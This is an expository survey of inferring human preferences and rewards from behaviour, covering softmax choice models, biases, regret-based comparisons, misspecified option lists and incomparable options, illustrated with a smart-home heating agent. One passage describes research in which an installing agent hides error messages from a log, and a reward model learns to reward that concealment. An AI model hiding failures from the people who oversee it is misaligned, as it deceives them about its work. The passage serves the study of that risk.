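- The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. The person wants exactly what she does and never makes a mistake.
- The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. Everything she does is a mistake.

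Simplicity also fails to distinguish a reward from its opposite. If we reverse the sign of the correct reward and have the correct planner reverse the sign of any reward it receives, the two changes cancel and the policy stays the same. For example, an occupant who loves warmth and is good at getting it behaves exactly like one who hates warmth and is equally bad at avoiding it. The reversals add almost nothing to the length of a program, so the two explanations are about equally simple.

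The softmax rule has the same ambiguity because it depends only on the product of β and the reward. A β of 5 with reward r gives the same probabilities as a β of −5 with reward −r. Researchers exclude the second possibility by assuming that β is positive. That assumption is very reasonable, but the choices provide no evidence for it.

Finally, the correct pair is more complicated than the absurd ones, because a realistic planner has to specify the size of every human bias. For example, people will pay more or less for goods depending on the last digits of their social security number, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational. In one experiment on lotteries, some participants changed their minds about the rational answer after hearing an argument for a different answer. A particular account of someone's biases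 therefore contains information that their policy does not.

Armstrong and Mindermann present this last step as a conjecture and support it with examples. Their main conclusion doesn't depend on it, because simplicity would give no reason to prefer the correct pair even if that pair were as simple as the absurd ones. Observing behavior in more environments wouldn't help either, because a rational agent and its opposite behave alike in all of them.

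### Replies

The length of a program depends on the programming language, so someone could invent a language in which a single character stands for the correct planner and reward. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this objection and limit their claim to languages that can express simple operations, such as reversing a sign or finding a maximum, in a short program. The limit seems fair, since nobody could design the special language without already knowing which planner and reward are correct.

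A more natural objection is that people regularly work out what others want, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that to do this, people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observing behaviour. They call these assumptions normative because the assumptions concern which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational.

Modest assumptions may be enough to exclude absurd pairs of reward and decision process. If people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, an occupant who heats her house every evening does not hate warmth. If people mostly care about results, her goal is not simply to do whatever she does. These assumptions still leave the harder problem of telling a preference from an ordinary bias, such as a love of warmth from a habit of forgetting to turn the heating down.

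Researchers could also study how people make decisions in tasks where their goal is almost certain. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues, who assumed that servers want to win the game and could then infer what they believed about their chances of winning with serves in different directions. A similar study could measure people's typical mistakes, and an observer could use the resulting planner to interpret choices whose goals are unknown. This works only if people make similar mistakes in both settings, and there is little reason to expect people's mistakes about tennis serves to resemble their mistakes about heating bills.

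Another proposal treats biases as a sensible use of limited thinking time in the environments where humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that anyone could carry this out in practice. They also object that it wrongly assumes people's goals are roughly equivalent to evolutionary fitness.

Armstrong and Mindermann see "no reason for despair". They mention a 2019 paper, then under review, that starts with a softmax planner and lets it adapt to a systematically irrational agent. Their argument rules out learning a reward from behaviour and simplicity alone, which none of the practical methods attempts. Learning a reward with the help of a few good assumptions may still be possible, but observers have to justify those assumptions on grounds other than behaviour and simplicity.

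### Known goals, unknown beliefs

Even when an observer knows what an agent wants and the agent is perfectly rational, its behaviour in a new environment can be unpredictable. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies an AI system that maximises a utility the observer can see. The system has correct beliefs about the effects of its decisions in the environment where the observer watches it, but the observer doesn't know what it believes about other environments.

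The main example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments. A hospital wants to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Out of every 100 patients in the original data, 40 had that level without the drug. Treatment 1 works for all 40, and treatment 2 works for only 20 of them.

The data don't show how the other 60 patients would respond once the drug had changed their blood pressure. If the system believes that only treatment 2 would work for them, it expects 40 successes from treatment 1 and 80 from treatment 2. If it believes that only treatment 1 would work, it expects 100 and 20. Both beliefs fit everything the observer has seen, so the observer can't rule out either choice, even though treatment 1 looks like the obvious prediction.

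With more relevant data, the observer could predict the choice. Suppose 80 of the 100 patients already had the required blood pressure, with the same success rates. Treatment 1 would work for at least 80 patients, and treatment 2 for at most 60 (40 of those 80, plus all of the other 20). The system would choose treatment 1 whatever it believed about the other 20. Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for ruling out a decision when the observer knows which variables will change and what values they will take. They also prove that observing the system in several environments narrows the range of possible behaviour. But if the system learns only that something has changed, and not how, no record of its past behaviour can rule out any decision.

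Some of the system's beliefs can't be inferred from its behaviour, even in the original environment. Bellot and colleagues consider whether it believes that a decision would have had the same value for a patient from a different group, which is one definition of fairness. Its behaviour is always compatible with believing that the decision is fair and with believing that it is far from fair. Behaviour does allow some limits to be inferred on how much harm the system believes a decision causes.

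The predictions become weaker still if the observer is also unsure of the system's goal. Suppose the system has its own measure of health, and at least 90% of patients who are healthy by the observed measure are also healthy by the system's. In the original example, the observer could be sure that treatment 1's expected success rate was no more than 40 percentage points below treatment 2's. Uncertainty about the goal raises this limit to 64 points. If the observer knows nothing about how the two measures are related, the limit is 100 points, which any behaviour would satisfy.

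## When people do not choose as the model assumes

Suppose the occupant has a stable reward function but doesn't choose the way the observer's choice model assumes. The softmax rule treats every departure from the best option as chance, but real departures often follow a pattern. If someone always underestimates how long a job will take, more data won't average out the error.

A good fit doesn't reveal a wrong assumption about how people choose either. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* points out that the maximum-entropy model can explain any policy that gives every action some probability. If a person chooses in some other way than the model assumes, the method still returns a reward, but it may not be hers. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument concerns observers who assume nothing about a person's biases, whereas the studies below look at what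 happens when observers make a specific but wrong assumption.

### Impatience and false beliefs

Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, yet would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. A fixed discount factor can't produce this reversal, because it reduces a reward's value by the same proportion for each day of delay. Hyperbolic discounting can produce it by dividing a reward that is d days away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. With k = 1, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so the person takes the $100. At 30 and 31 days away, the $100 and $110 are worth $3.23 and $3.44, so the person prefers the $110.

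Suppose a warm evening is worth 5 to the occupant, and the money she would save by waiting is worth 8 but reaches her a day later. That evening, warmth counts as 5 and the saving as 4, so she turns on the heating. The day before, warmth would have counted as 2.5 and the saving as 2.67, so she would have chosen to wait. Her values are the same on both days. An observer who sees only the evenings will conclude that she cares more about warmth than money, and a smart-grid agent that asks her at six o'clock will store the answer she gives under temptation.

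Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built such biases into the choice model. In their example, two people walk through a small town to find lunch. Alice, a naive planner, takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut shop on the way and goes in. She didn't foresee that the donuts would tempt her more when she was close to them. Beth has similar tastes but is a sophisticated planner, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

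The program compares many possible walkers, who differ in their tastes, their beliefs about which places are open, their impatience and how randomly they act. It uses Bayes' theorem to infer which of them could have taken the observed route. From Alice's route, it infers that she either acts very randomly or is naive. If she is naive, she must prefer the cafe to the donuts, but not by enough to resist them. If a noodle shop along Beth's detour is closed, another possible explanation for the detour is that she wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed.

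In one test, a walker chose the donut shop twice and the cafe once. The program assigned a probability of 0.59 to her preferring the cafe, because her one detour could be explained as an attempt to avoid temptation. A model that did not account for this kind of impatience inferred that she preferred donuts and treated the detour as noise.

Evans and colleagues then compared the program with people's judgements. When 120 people were told that the walker had accurate information and had gone to the cafe twice before, they rated temptation highest as an explanation. Another 71 people, who weren't told this, wrote their own explanations, which more often involved false beliefs or simple preferences. In the test with three lunches, 54% of 50 people thought that the walker preferred the cafe, with a margin of error of 7 points. Evans and colleagues describe this as a majority, but the margin includes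 an even split. The walkers were fictional, so although the experiments show that the program reasons somewhat like people, they can't show that either is right.

### Learning the bias from data

Building a bias into the model helps only if the person has that bias. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline after several late nights. An observer who assumes the bias is impatience might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and an assistant acting on this inference could delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

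Shah and colleagues tried to learn the bias along with the reward. They trained a neural network as a planner that takes a map and a reward function and predicts what the person will do. To separate the bias from the reward, they assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and added one of two further assumptions. The first was that the observer knows the person's reward in some tasks. They trained the planner on those tasks and used it to infer the rewards in the others. The second was that the person is close to optimal. In this case, they first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the planner and the inferred rewards together.

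The demonstrators were programs moving around random 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that carried a reward or penalty. Six demonstrators followed their plans exactly. One was optimal, and the others were naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident. Six more had the same plans but acted with softmax noise. Each method received 8,000 demonstrations, and in the first version 7,000 of these came with known rewards. The table shows the percentage of the maximum reward that an agent earned when it planned with the inferred reward.

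| Demonstrator | Assume optimal | Assume softmax | Learn bias, some rewards known | Learn bias, no rewards known | Exact planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Naive | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| Optimal with noise | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
| Naive with noise | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
| Average of all 12 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

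The first four methods all used a neural network as the planner, so they differed only in what they assumed about the person. Learning the bias did better on average than either fixed assumption. When no rewards were known, it was essential to start from an optimal planner, and the average fell to 2.6% without it.

In the last column, an exact planner that assumes an optimal demonstrator replaces the network. Shah and colleagues conclude that the inaccuracy of neural planners outweighs the benefit of learning biases. Their results support this for the six demonstrators without noise, where the exact planner did best even when its assumption was slightly wrong. With noisy demonstrators, it often failed badly. An exact planner that allowed for noise might have done well on both groups, but the table doesn't include one. The experiments used no human demonstrators, whose biases may change from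 one task to the next.

A bias can even make a person's values easier to infer, if the observer knows about the bias. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person standing near a dangerous hole, with rewards in two directions. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the choice doesn't reveal which one they want. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward.

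### Judging the decision instead of the reward

Methods that learn from comparisons between clips of behaviour usually assume people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives a case where this seems wrong. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. Only the second clip contains a penalty, so the first has the higher total, yet most people would probably prefer the second.

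Knox and colleagues propose that people judge clips by regret, which measures how far the decisions in a clip fell short of the best ones:

regret = Σ [max Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The sum runs over the steps of the clip, a is the action taken, and the maximum is over all actions available in that state. A clip has zero regret if every decision in it was optimal. The probability of preferring the first clip is σ(regret of second − regret of first), where σ is the logistic function.

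The two models can make very different predictions, as the heating example shows. At five o'clock, heating gives the occupant an immediate reward of −0.3 and a total return of 0.6, while waiting gives her 0 for both. Suppose she compares a clip of heating with a clip of waiting, both ending just before six. With β = 5 in both models, the summed-reward model predicts that she will prefer the heating clip only 18% of the time, because the clip includes the negative reward for heating but not the later reward from a warm house. The regret model predicts that she will prefer it 95% of the time, because heating has a regret of 0 and waiting has a regret of 0.6.

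If she judges by regret but the program assumes she judges by summed reward, it will infer that an hour of heating is worth 0.6 more to her than an hour of waiting. The program has actually learned each action's advantage, which is its Q-value minus the best Q-value in that state. Here the advantages are 0 for heating and −0.6 for waiting. They equal the true reward plus a shaping term whose potential is the value of each state, so an agent that treats them as rewards will again heat the draughty house without any benefit. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies the consequences of treating advantages as rewards.

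To see which model fits real people, Knox and colleagues designed a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. A van earned 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. Each move cost 1 or 2 points depending on the road, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Online workers learned the rules, with the points presented as dollars, and played several rounds. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. Removing people who had misunderstood the game left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

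The average loss was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for the summed-reward model, compared with 0.69 for guessing, so the models typically gave people's actual answers probabilities of about 57% and 54%. Both models did better than guessing, but only slightly, and left most of the variation in people's answers unexplained. More direct evidence came from pairs with the same difference in summed reward, where people tended to favour the clip in which the van's prospects improved more.

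With training sets of about 180 preferences or more, both models always led to nearly optimal policies. With about 20 to 90, the regret model did so more often. Knox and colleagues had collected some of the data solely to help the summed-reward model. Without that data, the summed-reward model led to a policy that did worse than moving at random. The regret model therefore seems to need less data, at least in this game.

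A model based on regret can also distinguish some reward functions that a model based on summed reward can't. Suppose every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. Adding 2 to the reward for every step raises it to 1, so the best policy is now to avoid the goal forever. The summed-reward model predicts the same answers as before, because both clips in a pair are equally long and gain the same amount. The regret model's predictions change because the new reward changes which decisions are good.

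The regret model requires a program to compute the optimal Q-values for every candidate reward it considers. It also assumes that people can recognise a good decision, but they might reward a lucky one, such as buying a lottery ticket that happens to win. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either outcomes or decisions, and that training and the design of the questions affect which they judge. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tries to make people's answers fit the model. In the house, people might well answer "Which hour was better for you?" and "In which hour did the agent make the better decision?" differently.

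The difference between the two models of choice may matter less for language models. Both choice models predict the same preferences if two trajectories start in the same state, run to the end and involve no chance. Two complete answers to the same prompt come close to meeting these conditions if the conversation ends there.

### Options the person never had

The choice model also needs the right list of options. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its bright packaging catches her eye. She doesn't notice a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she compared both will infer that she likes bright packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

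A broken boiler would have a similar effect. Suppose an observer thinks the occupant's weight on well-being is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.3, and doesn't know that she can't heat the house. If she waits on two cold evenings, the observer will treat this as a choice and raise the probability that she puts sustainability first from 50% to 95%.

Freedman and colleagues simulated several versions of this mistake on four 20-by-20 grids containing lava and a goal. A simulated person chose the best path from her own list, and the robot interpreted the choice using a different list. The table shows the average return the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options. The "best option" is the best path on either list.

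| The robot's list | Could the person choose the best option? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out some of her options | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds options she didn't have | Yes | −0.04 |
| Leaves out some and adds others | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds options she didn't have | No | 0.228 |
| Leaves out some and adds others | No | 2.059 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so most mistakes didn't change what the robot did. The last row contained some very large losses, up to 24.7. In one example, the person could choose between only two paths, both bad, and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list contained her path and others that were shorter and had less lava, but not the path she had rejected. Her choice was therefore the worst on the robot's list, and the robot inferred that she liked both lava and longer paths.

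The losses in the first two rows are equal in size and opposite in sign. This happens whenever the robot and the person swap lists, provided that the person would choose the same path from both. If the two arrangements are equally likely, the expected loss is zero. But people's blind spots are unlikely to be so balanced. A shopper may often overlook a packet that the robot can see, while the robot may rarely miss one that the shopper can see.

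Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should assume too many options rather than too few, since this makes the worst case less likely. That advice would not have helped with the peanuts, where the robot wrongly included a packet that the shopper hadn't noticed. They also suggest that a robot could check its list of options with the person, which seems more promising. If the person does something that isn't on the list, the robot can at least detect that its model is wrong and fall back on a safe policy.

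### Two copies of the same option

The softmax rule can go wrong even when the list of options is correct. Suppose the occupant likes full heating and waiting equally, so she chooses each half the time. The interface then adds a second version of full heating that uses 590 watt-hours instead of 600. All three options have practically the same reward, so softmax gives each a probability of about 1/3. The predicted probability of waiting has dropped from 1/2 to about 1/3 because of a difference she doesn't care about. More plausibly, she would still wait half the time and choose each version of full heating a quarter of the time.

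Rawat and Rust note that economists call the softmax rule the multinomial logit. Economists usually illustrate a problem with it using a commuter who is indifferent between driving and taking a red bus. If the bus company paints half of its buses blue, the rule predicts that the commuter will be less likely to drive, even though only the color of some buses has changed.

The error comes from the assumption, in the economists' derivation of softmax, that the private bonuses and penalties of different options are independent. When a guest has a cold, both versions of full heating become more attractive on the same evening, so their bonuses are not independent. Softmax treats the second version as another independent chance of a large bonus, and therefore overestimates the probability that heating is chosen.

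When a program infers values from choices, the error is in the opposite direction. If the occupant waits half the time and picks each version of heating a quarter of the time, she waits twice as often as she picks either version. With β = 5, the program estimates that waiting is worth log(2)/5, or about 0.14, more to her than full heating. In the household example, it would estimate her weight on well-being at 0.40, when the true value is 0.5. With ten near-copies of full heating, the estimate would fall to 0.17. An interface that lists many variations on one kind of action will therefore make its users appear to dislike it.

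A designer can reduce the problem by removing near-copies before showing the list. The smart-grid system's 3% filter does this, but it keeps two actions that differ by 4% on one parameter, a difference most users would hardly notice. It also keeps actions with similar scores that draw on different sources of power, which are copies only to a user who doesn't care where her power comes from.

Another solution is to change the choice model. The program can group similar options, use softmax to predict which group the person chooses, and then predict the choice within that group. If the two versions of full heating form one group, this gives the plausible probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Freedman and colleagues also mention a 2020 model by Bobu and colleagues that accounts for people's indifference between similar options. Both methods require someone to decide which options count as similar,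 and the person choosing may disagree. The program should also store the full list of options it showed the user, because nobody can correct for copies later without it.

### Seeing only part of what happened

People can also misjudge a trajectory because they see only part of it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) gives the example of an agent that installs software while a person sees only the log. The agent can run a command that keeps error messages out of the log, so the log may be empty even after a failure. The paper models the person with a belief function, which gives a probability to each sequence of events that could have produced what she sees.

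Suppose a problem-free run is worth 1 to her and a failed one −1. One agent fails and leaves the error in the log, so she correctly values its work at −1. Another fails in the same way but hides the error. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that an empty log conceals a failure, she values that agent's work at 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. With β = 1, she will prefer the second agent's work 80% of the time, although both failed. A reward model trained on her answers will learn to reward hiding errors. Being more suspicious would weaken her preference for the second agent's work, but in this example the preference would disappear only if she were certain that an empty log concealed a failure.

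She is choosing sensibly given what she knows. The observer makes the mistake of treating her answer as a judgement about what really happened. Jeon and colleagues' grounding function could represent this correctly by mapping each log to the sequences of events she considers possible, with their probabilities. The observer would then have to know how suspicious she is, which may vary. In the example from the paper, she might judge an entirely empty log differently from one that is empty after a successful driver installation.

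### What a menu repairs

The smart-grid system's explicit menu solves part of the problem with unknown options, because the program won't count an option as rejected if the user couldn't have chosen it. But the menu doesn't show which options she considered. Each action comes with six parameters and four predicted scores, so a menu of seven contains 70 numbers. A tired user may look only at the first few actions, or only at the bars for well-being, and miss the rest, as the shopper missed the packet of peanuts.

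She may also misread a score. Suppose she puts a weight of only 0.3 on well-being, but reads the sustainability of full heating as 0.7 when it is 0.2. She will choose full heating because it seems good on both values. From her choice, a program would infer that her weight on well-being is at least 0.5. The same would happen if she read the chart correctly but the prediction was wrong. An interface could catch some of these errors by showing her afterwards what her choice did and asking whether she would choose it again.

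A menu also can't show how she feels about options that training never found. If she chooses full heating (A) over B and C, she may still prefer an option D that offers nearly as much warmth and twice the sustainability. Her choice is good evidence that she prefers full heating to B and C, but not that full heating is what she wants on cold evenings.

### How much a small error matters

No choice model will describe people perfectly, so it matters whether a slightly wrong model gives only a slightly wrong reward. Skalse and Abate study this question in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), Hong and Bhatia find that small biases in the worst possible places can cause arbitrarily large errors in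 the inferred reward. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, however, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. They checked these results with both simulated and human data.

The softmax rule shows how both can be true. Suppose the occupant heats on 99 evenings out of 100. With β = 5, an observer infers that heating is worth 0.92 more to her than waiting. If a habit that the model leaves out raises this to 9,999 evenings out of 10,000, the inferred difference doubles to 1.84, although her behaviour has changed by less than one percentage point. The estimate grows without limit as the probability of waiting approaches zero. Errors have much less effect when she chooses both options often. If the probability of heating stays between 10% and 90%, an error of one percentage point changes the inferred difference by at most about 0.02.

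If a person makes the same choice almost every time, that is good evidence of which option they prefer but poor evidence of how strongly they prefer it. An observer who wants to measure the strength should look at choices between options that the person values almost equally.

Some errors in the model are harmless. If the observer assumes a β of 5 and the true value is 10, every inferred difference in a single decision will be twice as large as it should be. Because all the differences double, an agent will still rank the options correctly, including gambles between them. A wrong discount factor is more harmful because it changes how much a warm house later counts against the cost of heating now. An agent can then choose wrongly when the warmth or the cost changes.

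### People who are still learning what they like

All of these models assume that people already know how good their options are. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers someone who is still finding out. A person might watch many kinds of films before discovering that she likes thrillers best. Her tastes don't change during this time, but her early choices are poor evidence of them. The observer sees what she chooses but not how much she enjoys it.

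Abdel Sadek and colleagues analyse two kinds of learner. The first is a no-regret learner, whose average shortfall compared with always taking the best action shrinks to zero over time. Her choices reveal only her best option. If she always watches thrillers, she may like every genre equally or dislike everything except thrillers, and no amount of data will distinguish these cases. An observer who guesses that her latest choice is her favourite will do almost as well as she does, but this guess doesn't help when no thrillers are available.

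The second kind of learner follows the softmax rule, using estimates of her own rewards that become accurate over time. She still sometimes chooses less attractive options, and how often she does so reveals how much she likes them. To estimate this, the observer can count her choices, take the logarithm of each option's share and divide by β. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error of this method shrinks to zero, as long as no option's share becomes too small.

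Suppose she first watches 30 films, divided equally among three genres, to find out what she likes. Once she knows her tastes, she watches thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%. With β = 1, thrillers are worth log(6), or 1.79, more to her than documentaries. After another 100 films, the observer's estimate of this difference is only 1.25, because the early films make her seem less selective than she is. After another 1,000, it is 1.71. An observer who knew when she had stopped exploring could ignore the early films and learn much faster.

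These results are purely theoretical, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that people with limited reasoning ability don't fit the softmax model exactly. The general problem is still relevant to the smart-grid system, because the agent in Chaput's test asked most of its questions at the start. A new user would probably give most of her answers before she had experienced the results of any of them, and the agent would keep using those answers after she had learned what she liked.

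## When a person or a group has no single ranking

So far we have assumed that a reward function exists, even if the evidence for it is ambiguous or the choice model is wrong. But some people may have no complete ranking of their options, and a group may have no common ranking even if each member has a complete one. A program that fits a reward function to their choices will still return one.

### Neither better nor equal

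*A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) describes Patricia, who is comparing two lives she might lead. Neither seems better for her overall, but they don't seem exactly equal either, because adding $1,000 to her salary in one life would not make it better than the other. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument for incomparability.

The same argument works for a cold evening. Suppose the occupant can't rank full heating (A) against waiting (C), and let A+ be full heating with five cents off the bill. The argument has four premises:

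1. A is not better for her than C, and C is not better than A.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than C.
4. If A and C were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than C.

By premise 1, neither A nor C is better, and premises 2, 3 and 4 imply that they are not equally good either. The philosopher Joseph Raz took this pattern as the mark of incommensurable options, which have no ranking at all. Ruth Chang thinks that such options can still be related in a fourth way, besides better, worse and equally good, which she calls parity. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) quotes her description of them as "in the same neighborhood of value" but very different in kind. A reward function can't represent either view, because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. If A and C have the same reward, adding five cents to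 one must make it the better option.

The usual reply is that one option is better, or they are equal, but the person doesn't know which. If the true difference could be as much as two dollars in either direction, five cents is very unlikely to settle the matter. This is convincing for heating, since the occupant doesn't know how cold she will feel at ten o'clock. It is less convincing for Patricia, because even if we imagine exactly how each life would go, it still seems that neither is better and that $1,000 wouldn't settle it. Anyone who gives the reply in her case has to accept that she might know every detail of both lives and still not know which is better.

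*A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* nevertheless argues against incomparability. Suppose lives a and b are incomparable, and a+ and b+ are slightly better versions of them. In one lottery, a coin decides which of two people gets a and which gets b. In another, both people get a+ if the coin lands heads and b+ if it lands tails. The second lottery seems better, because it gives each person the same chances of slightly better lives. Yet each of its outcomes is incomparable with each outcome of the first, and it is odd for a lottery to be better when none of its outcomes is better than any outcome of the other. This oddity counts against incomparability, but someone who believes in incomparability could accept it. The argument probably won't convince people who find Patricia's case compelling.

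### What a forced choice records

Surveys that collect preferences for AI systems generally don't accept "I can't compare them" as an answer. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that this can make a fully rational person look less than rational. Suppose the occupant always takes A+ over A, but picks at random whenever she has to choose between waiting and either version of full heating. A quarter of the time, she will choose A over C, C over A+ and A+ over A. These choices form a cycle, so they fail Houthakker's test of consistency, although none of them was a mistake.

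The Bradley–Terry model also misrepresents her preferences. If she takes A+ over A 99% of the time and splits evenly on the other two pairs, the best-fitting rewards at β = 1 are 0.74 for A+, 0 for C and −0.74 for A. The model then predicts that she will choose A+ over C, and C over A, 68% of the time each. These rewards place waiting between two versions of full heating that differ by five cents, which she would find absurd. Someone looking only at the rewards would miss the error, but could find it by comparing the predictions with her answers for each pair.

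A forced choice can also exaggerate a small preference. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. When the patients differed only in having three or four drinks a week, people who had to choose overwhelmingly picked the one who drank less. Most people who could flip a coin instead did so. If 95% of forced answers favour the lighter drinker, the Bradley–Terry model gives a reward difference of 2.9 at β = 1, which is large for a choice that most people would leave to a coin flip.

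### Two meanings of "dilemma"

In moral philosophy, a person faces a dilemma when she ought to do each of two things but can't do both. McElfresh and colleagues give the example of *Sophie's Choice*, in which a concentration camp guard tells a mother to choose which of her two children he will kill, and says he will kill both if she refuses. The dilemma is symmetrical, because every reason to save one child is also a reason to save the other. Many philosophers think that flipping a coin is often an acceptable response to such cases. In other dilemmas the duties differ, as in Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student in wartime France who had to choose between caring for his mother and leaving to join the Free French.

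Some philosophers deny that real dilemmas exist. If Sophie ought to save one child and ought to save the other, they argue, then she ought to save both, and nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. Bernard Williams rejected the step from two separate duties to a single duty to do both. He also pointed out that someone who acted for the best may still regret what she failed to do, which suggests that the duty she broke did not disappear. His opponents can reply that people also regret bad outcomes that were nobody's fault.

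A smart-grid dilemma depends only on the user's thresholds, so it can arise without any conflict between duties. Suppose there are only two actions, one scoring 0.5 on every value and the other 0.4. With thresholds of 0.6, this counts as a dilemma even though the first action is obviously better. The dilemma disappears if the user lowers her thresholds to 0.5, whereas Sophie would still face hers if she lowered her expectations.

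The agent can also miss a dilemma in the philosopher's sense. Suppose the occupant has promised an elderly guest a warm room and promised a neighbour the last of the energy in a shared battery, and there isn't enough for both. If some action meets her thresholds, the agent will take it without asking her, because no judging agent scores promises. She will owe an apology to whoever she lets down, and a stored action can't take account of that.

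According to *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025), Chang thinks that a machine facing a hard choice should halt and wait for human input. This resembles the smart-grid system, but her hard choices are between options on a par, which might all be very good. She also holds that picking arbitrarily between them is never permissible in itself. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* disagrees about some hard choices, and it is hard to see what would be wrong with flipping a coin over one evening's heating. An agent that followed Chang's advice would also have to know which options its user considers on a par, which scores on four values don't show.

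### Flipping a coin for a kidney

McElfresh and colleagues tested the common assumption that people are indecisive only when two options are about equally good. Participants compared patients who differed in age, drinking and number of young dependents. In the first study, 62 people could flip a coin instead of choosing, while 60 others had to pick a patient. Both groups answered 15 questions.

The people who could flip a coin did so 275 times, and otherwise gave 581 votes to the more popular patients and 74 to the less popular ones. The people who had to choose gave 751 and 149, so the more popular patients got 83% of the forced votes. In the group that could flip, they got 89% of the votes if the flips are left out, and 77% if each flip counts as half a vote for each patient. If the groups were otherwise alike, people who would have flipped a coin must have favoured the more popular patient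 about 71% of the time when forced to choose, compared with 89% when people chose freely. McElfresh and colleagues found statistically significant differences between the forced 83% and both the 89% and 77% figures, but their test assumes independent votes, and each person cast 15.

In the second study, two groups of 132 people each made 40 comparisons. McElfresh and colleagues fitted several models to half of each person's answers and tested them on the other half. Most of the models score each possible answer and apply the softmax rule to the scores. In the model for options that are too similar, for example, the score for picking a patient is that patient's advantage over the other, and the score for flipping a coin is a fixed threshold. The table shows how many people each model fitted best, leaving out 26 people who never used the coin.

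| Model | Coin allowed (106 people) | Forced choice (132 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Indecisive when options are too similar | 29 | 26 |
| Indecisive when options are very different | 11 | 31 |
| Indecisive when both options are bad | 8 | 1 |
| Indecisive when both options are good | 22 | 1 |
| Indecisive unless one option is better on every feature | 0 | 2 |
| Standard softmax | 5 | 4 |
| Random answers | 1 | 6 |
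| Neural network | 30 | 61 |

The model for two bad options, the closest to a smart-grid dilemma, was the best fit for only eight people. More people seem to hesitate when both patients deserve a kidney, a situation in which the smart-grid agent would decide by itself. These counts are rough because each person's model was fitted to only 20 answers. They also don't show whether anyone's options are truly incomparable, because most of the models assume that each person assigns a number to every patient and hesitates for some other reason.

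Replacing human judges with language models would probably hide even more indecision. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that language models rarely express indecision about such cases, regardless of how the option is worded, while people express it more often.

### Asking the same question again

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people about kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 questions, six of which were repeated in every session with the patients and features in a different order. Three of the six were meant to be easy and three hard. The analysis covers people who answered at least half of the questions (19 of 30 in the first study and 52 of 82 in the second).

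The second study asked each repeated question twice per session. People gave their own most common answer at least 99% of the time on the easy questions and 86 to 88% of the time on the hard ones. Someone who answered a question 20 times by flipping a coin would score about 59%, so most people did lean toward one answer even on hard questions. Individual scores on the six hard questions ranged from 50 to 100%, and only five of the 52 people never changed an answer to any of them.

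People took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1 on one hard question, so carelessness doesn't explain the changes. They were also less consistent when a weighted sum fitted to their answers gave the two patients similar scores. The softmax rule predicts this pattern, so a person with a stable reward function can still be somewhat inconsistent.

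In a second analysis, Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for all 5.76 million possible pairs of patients. On average, the predictions of two models of the same person matched on 80% of pairs, while those of models of different people matched on 73%. Limited data caused some of the disagreement, since the predictions matched on only 89% of pairs even for a simulated person who always followed the same rule. Even so, surveying each person only once may give a rather poor picture of what that person would say next week.

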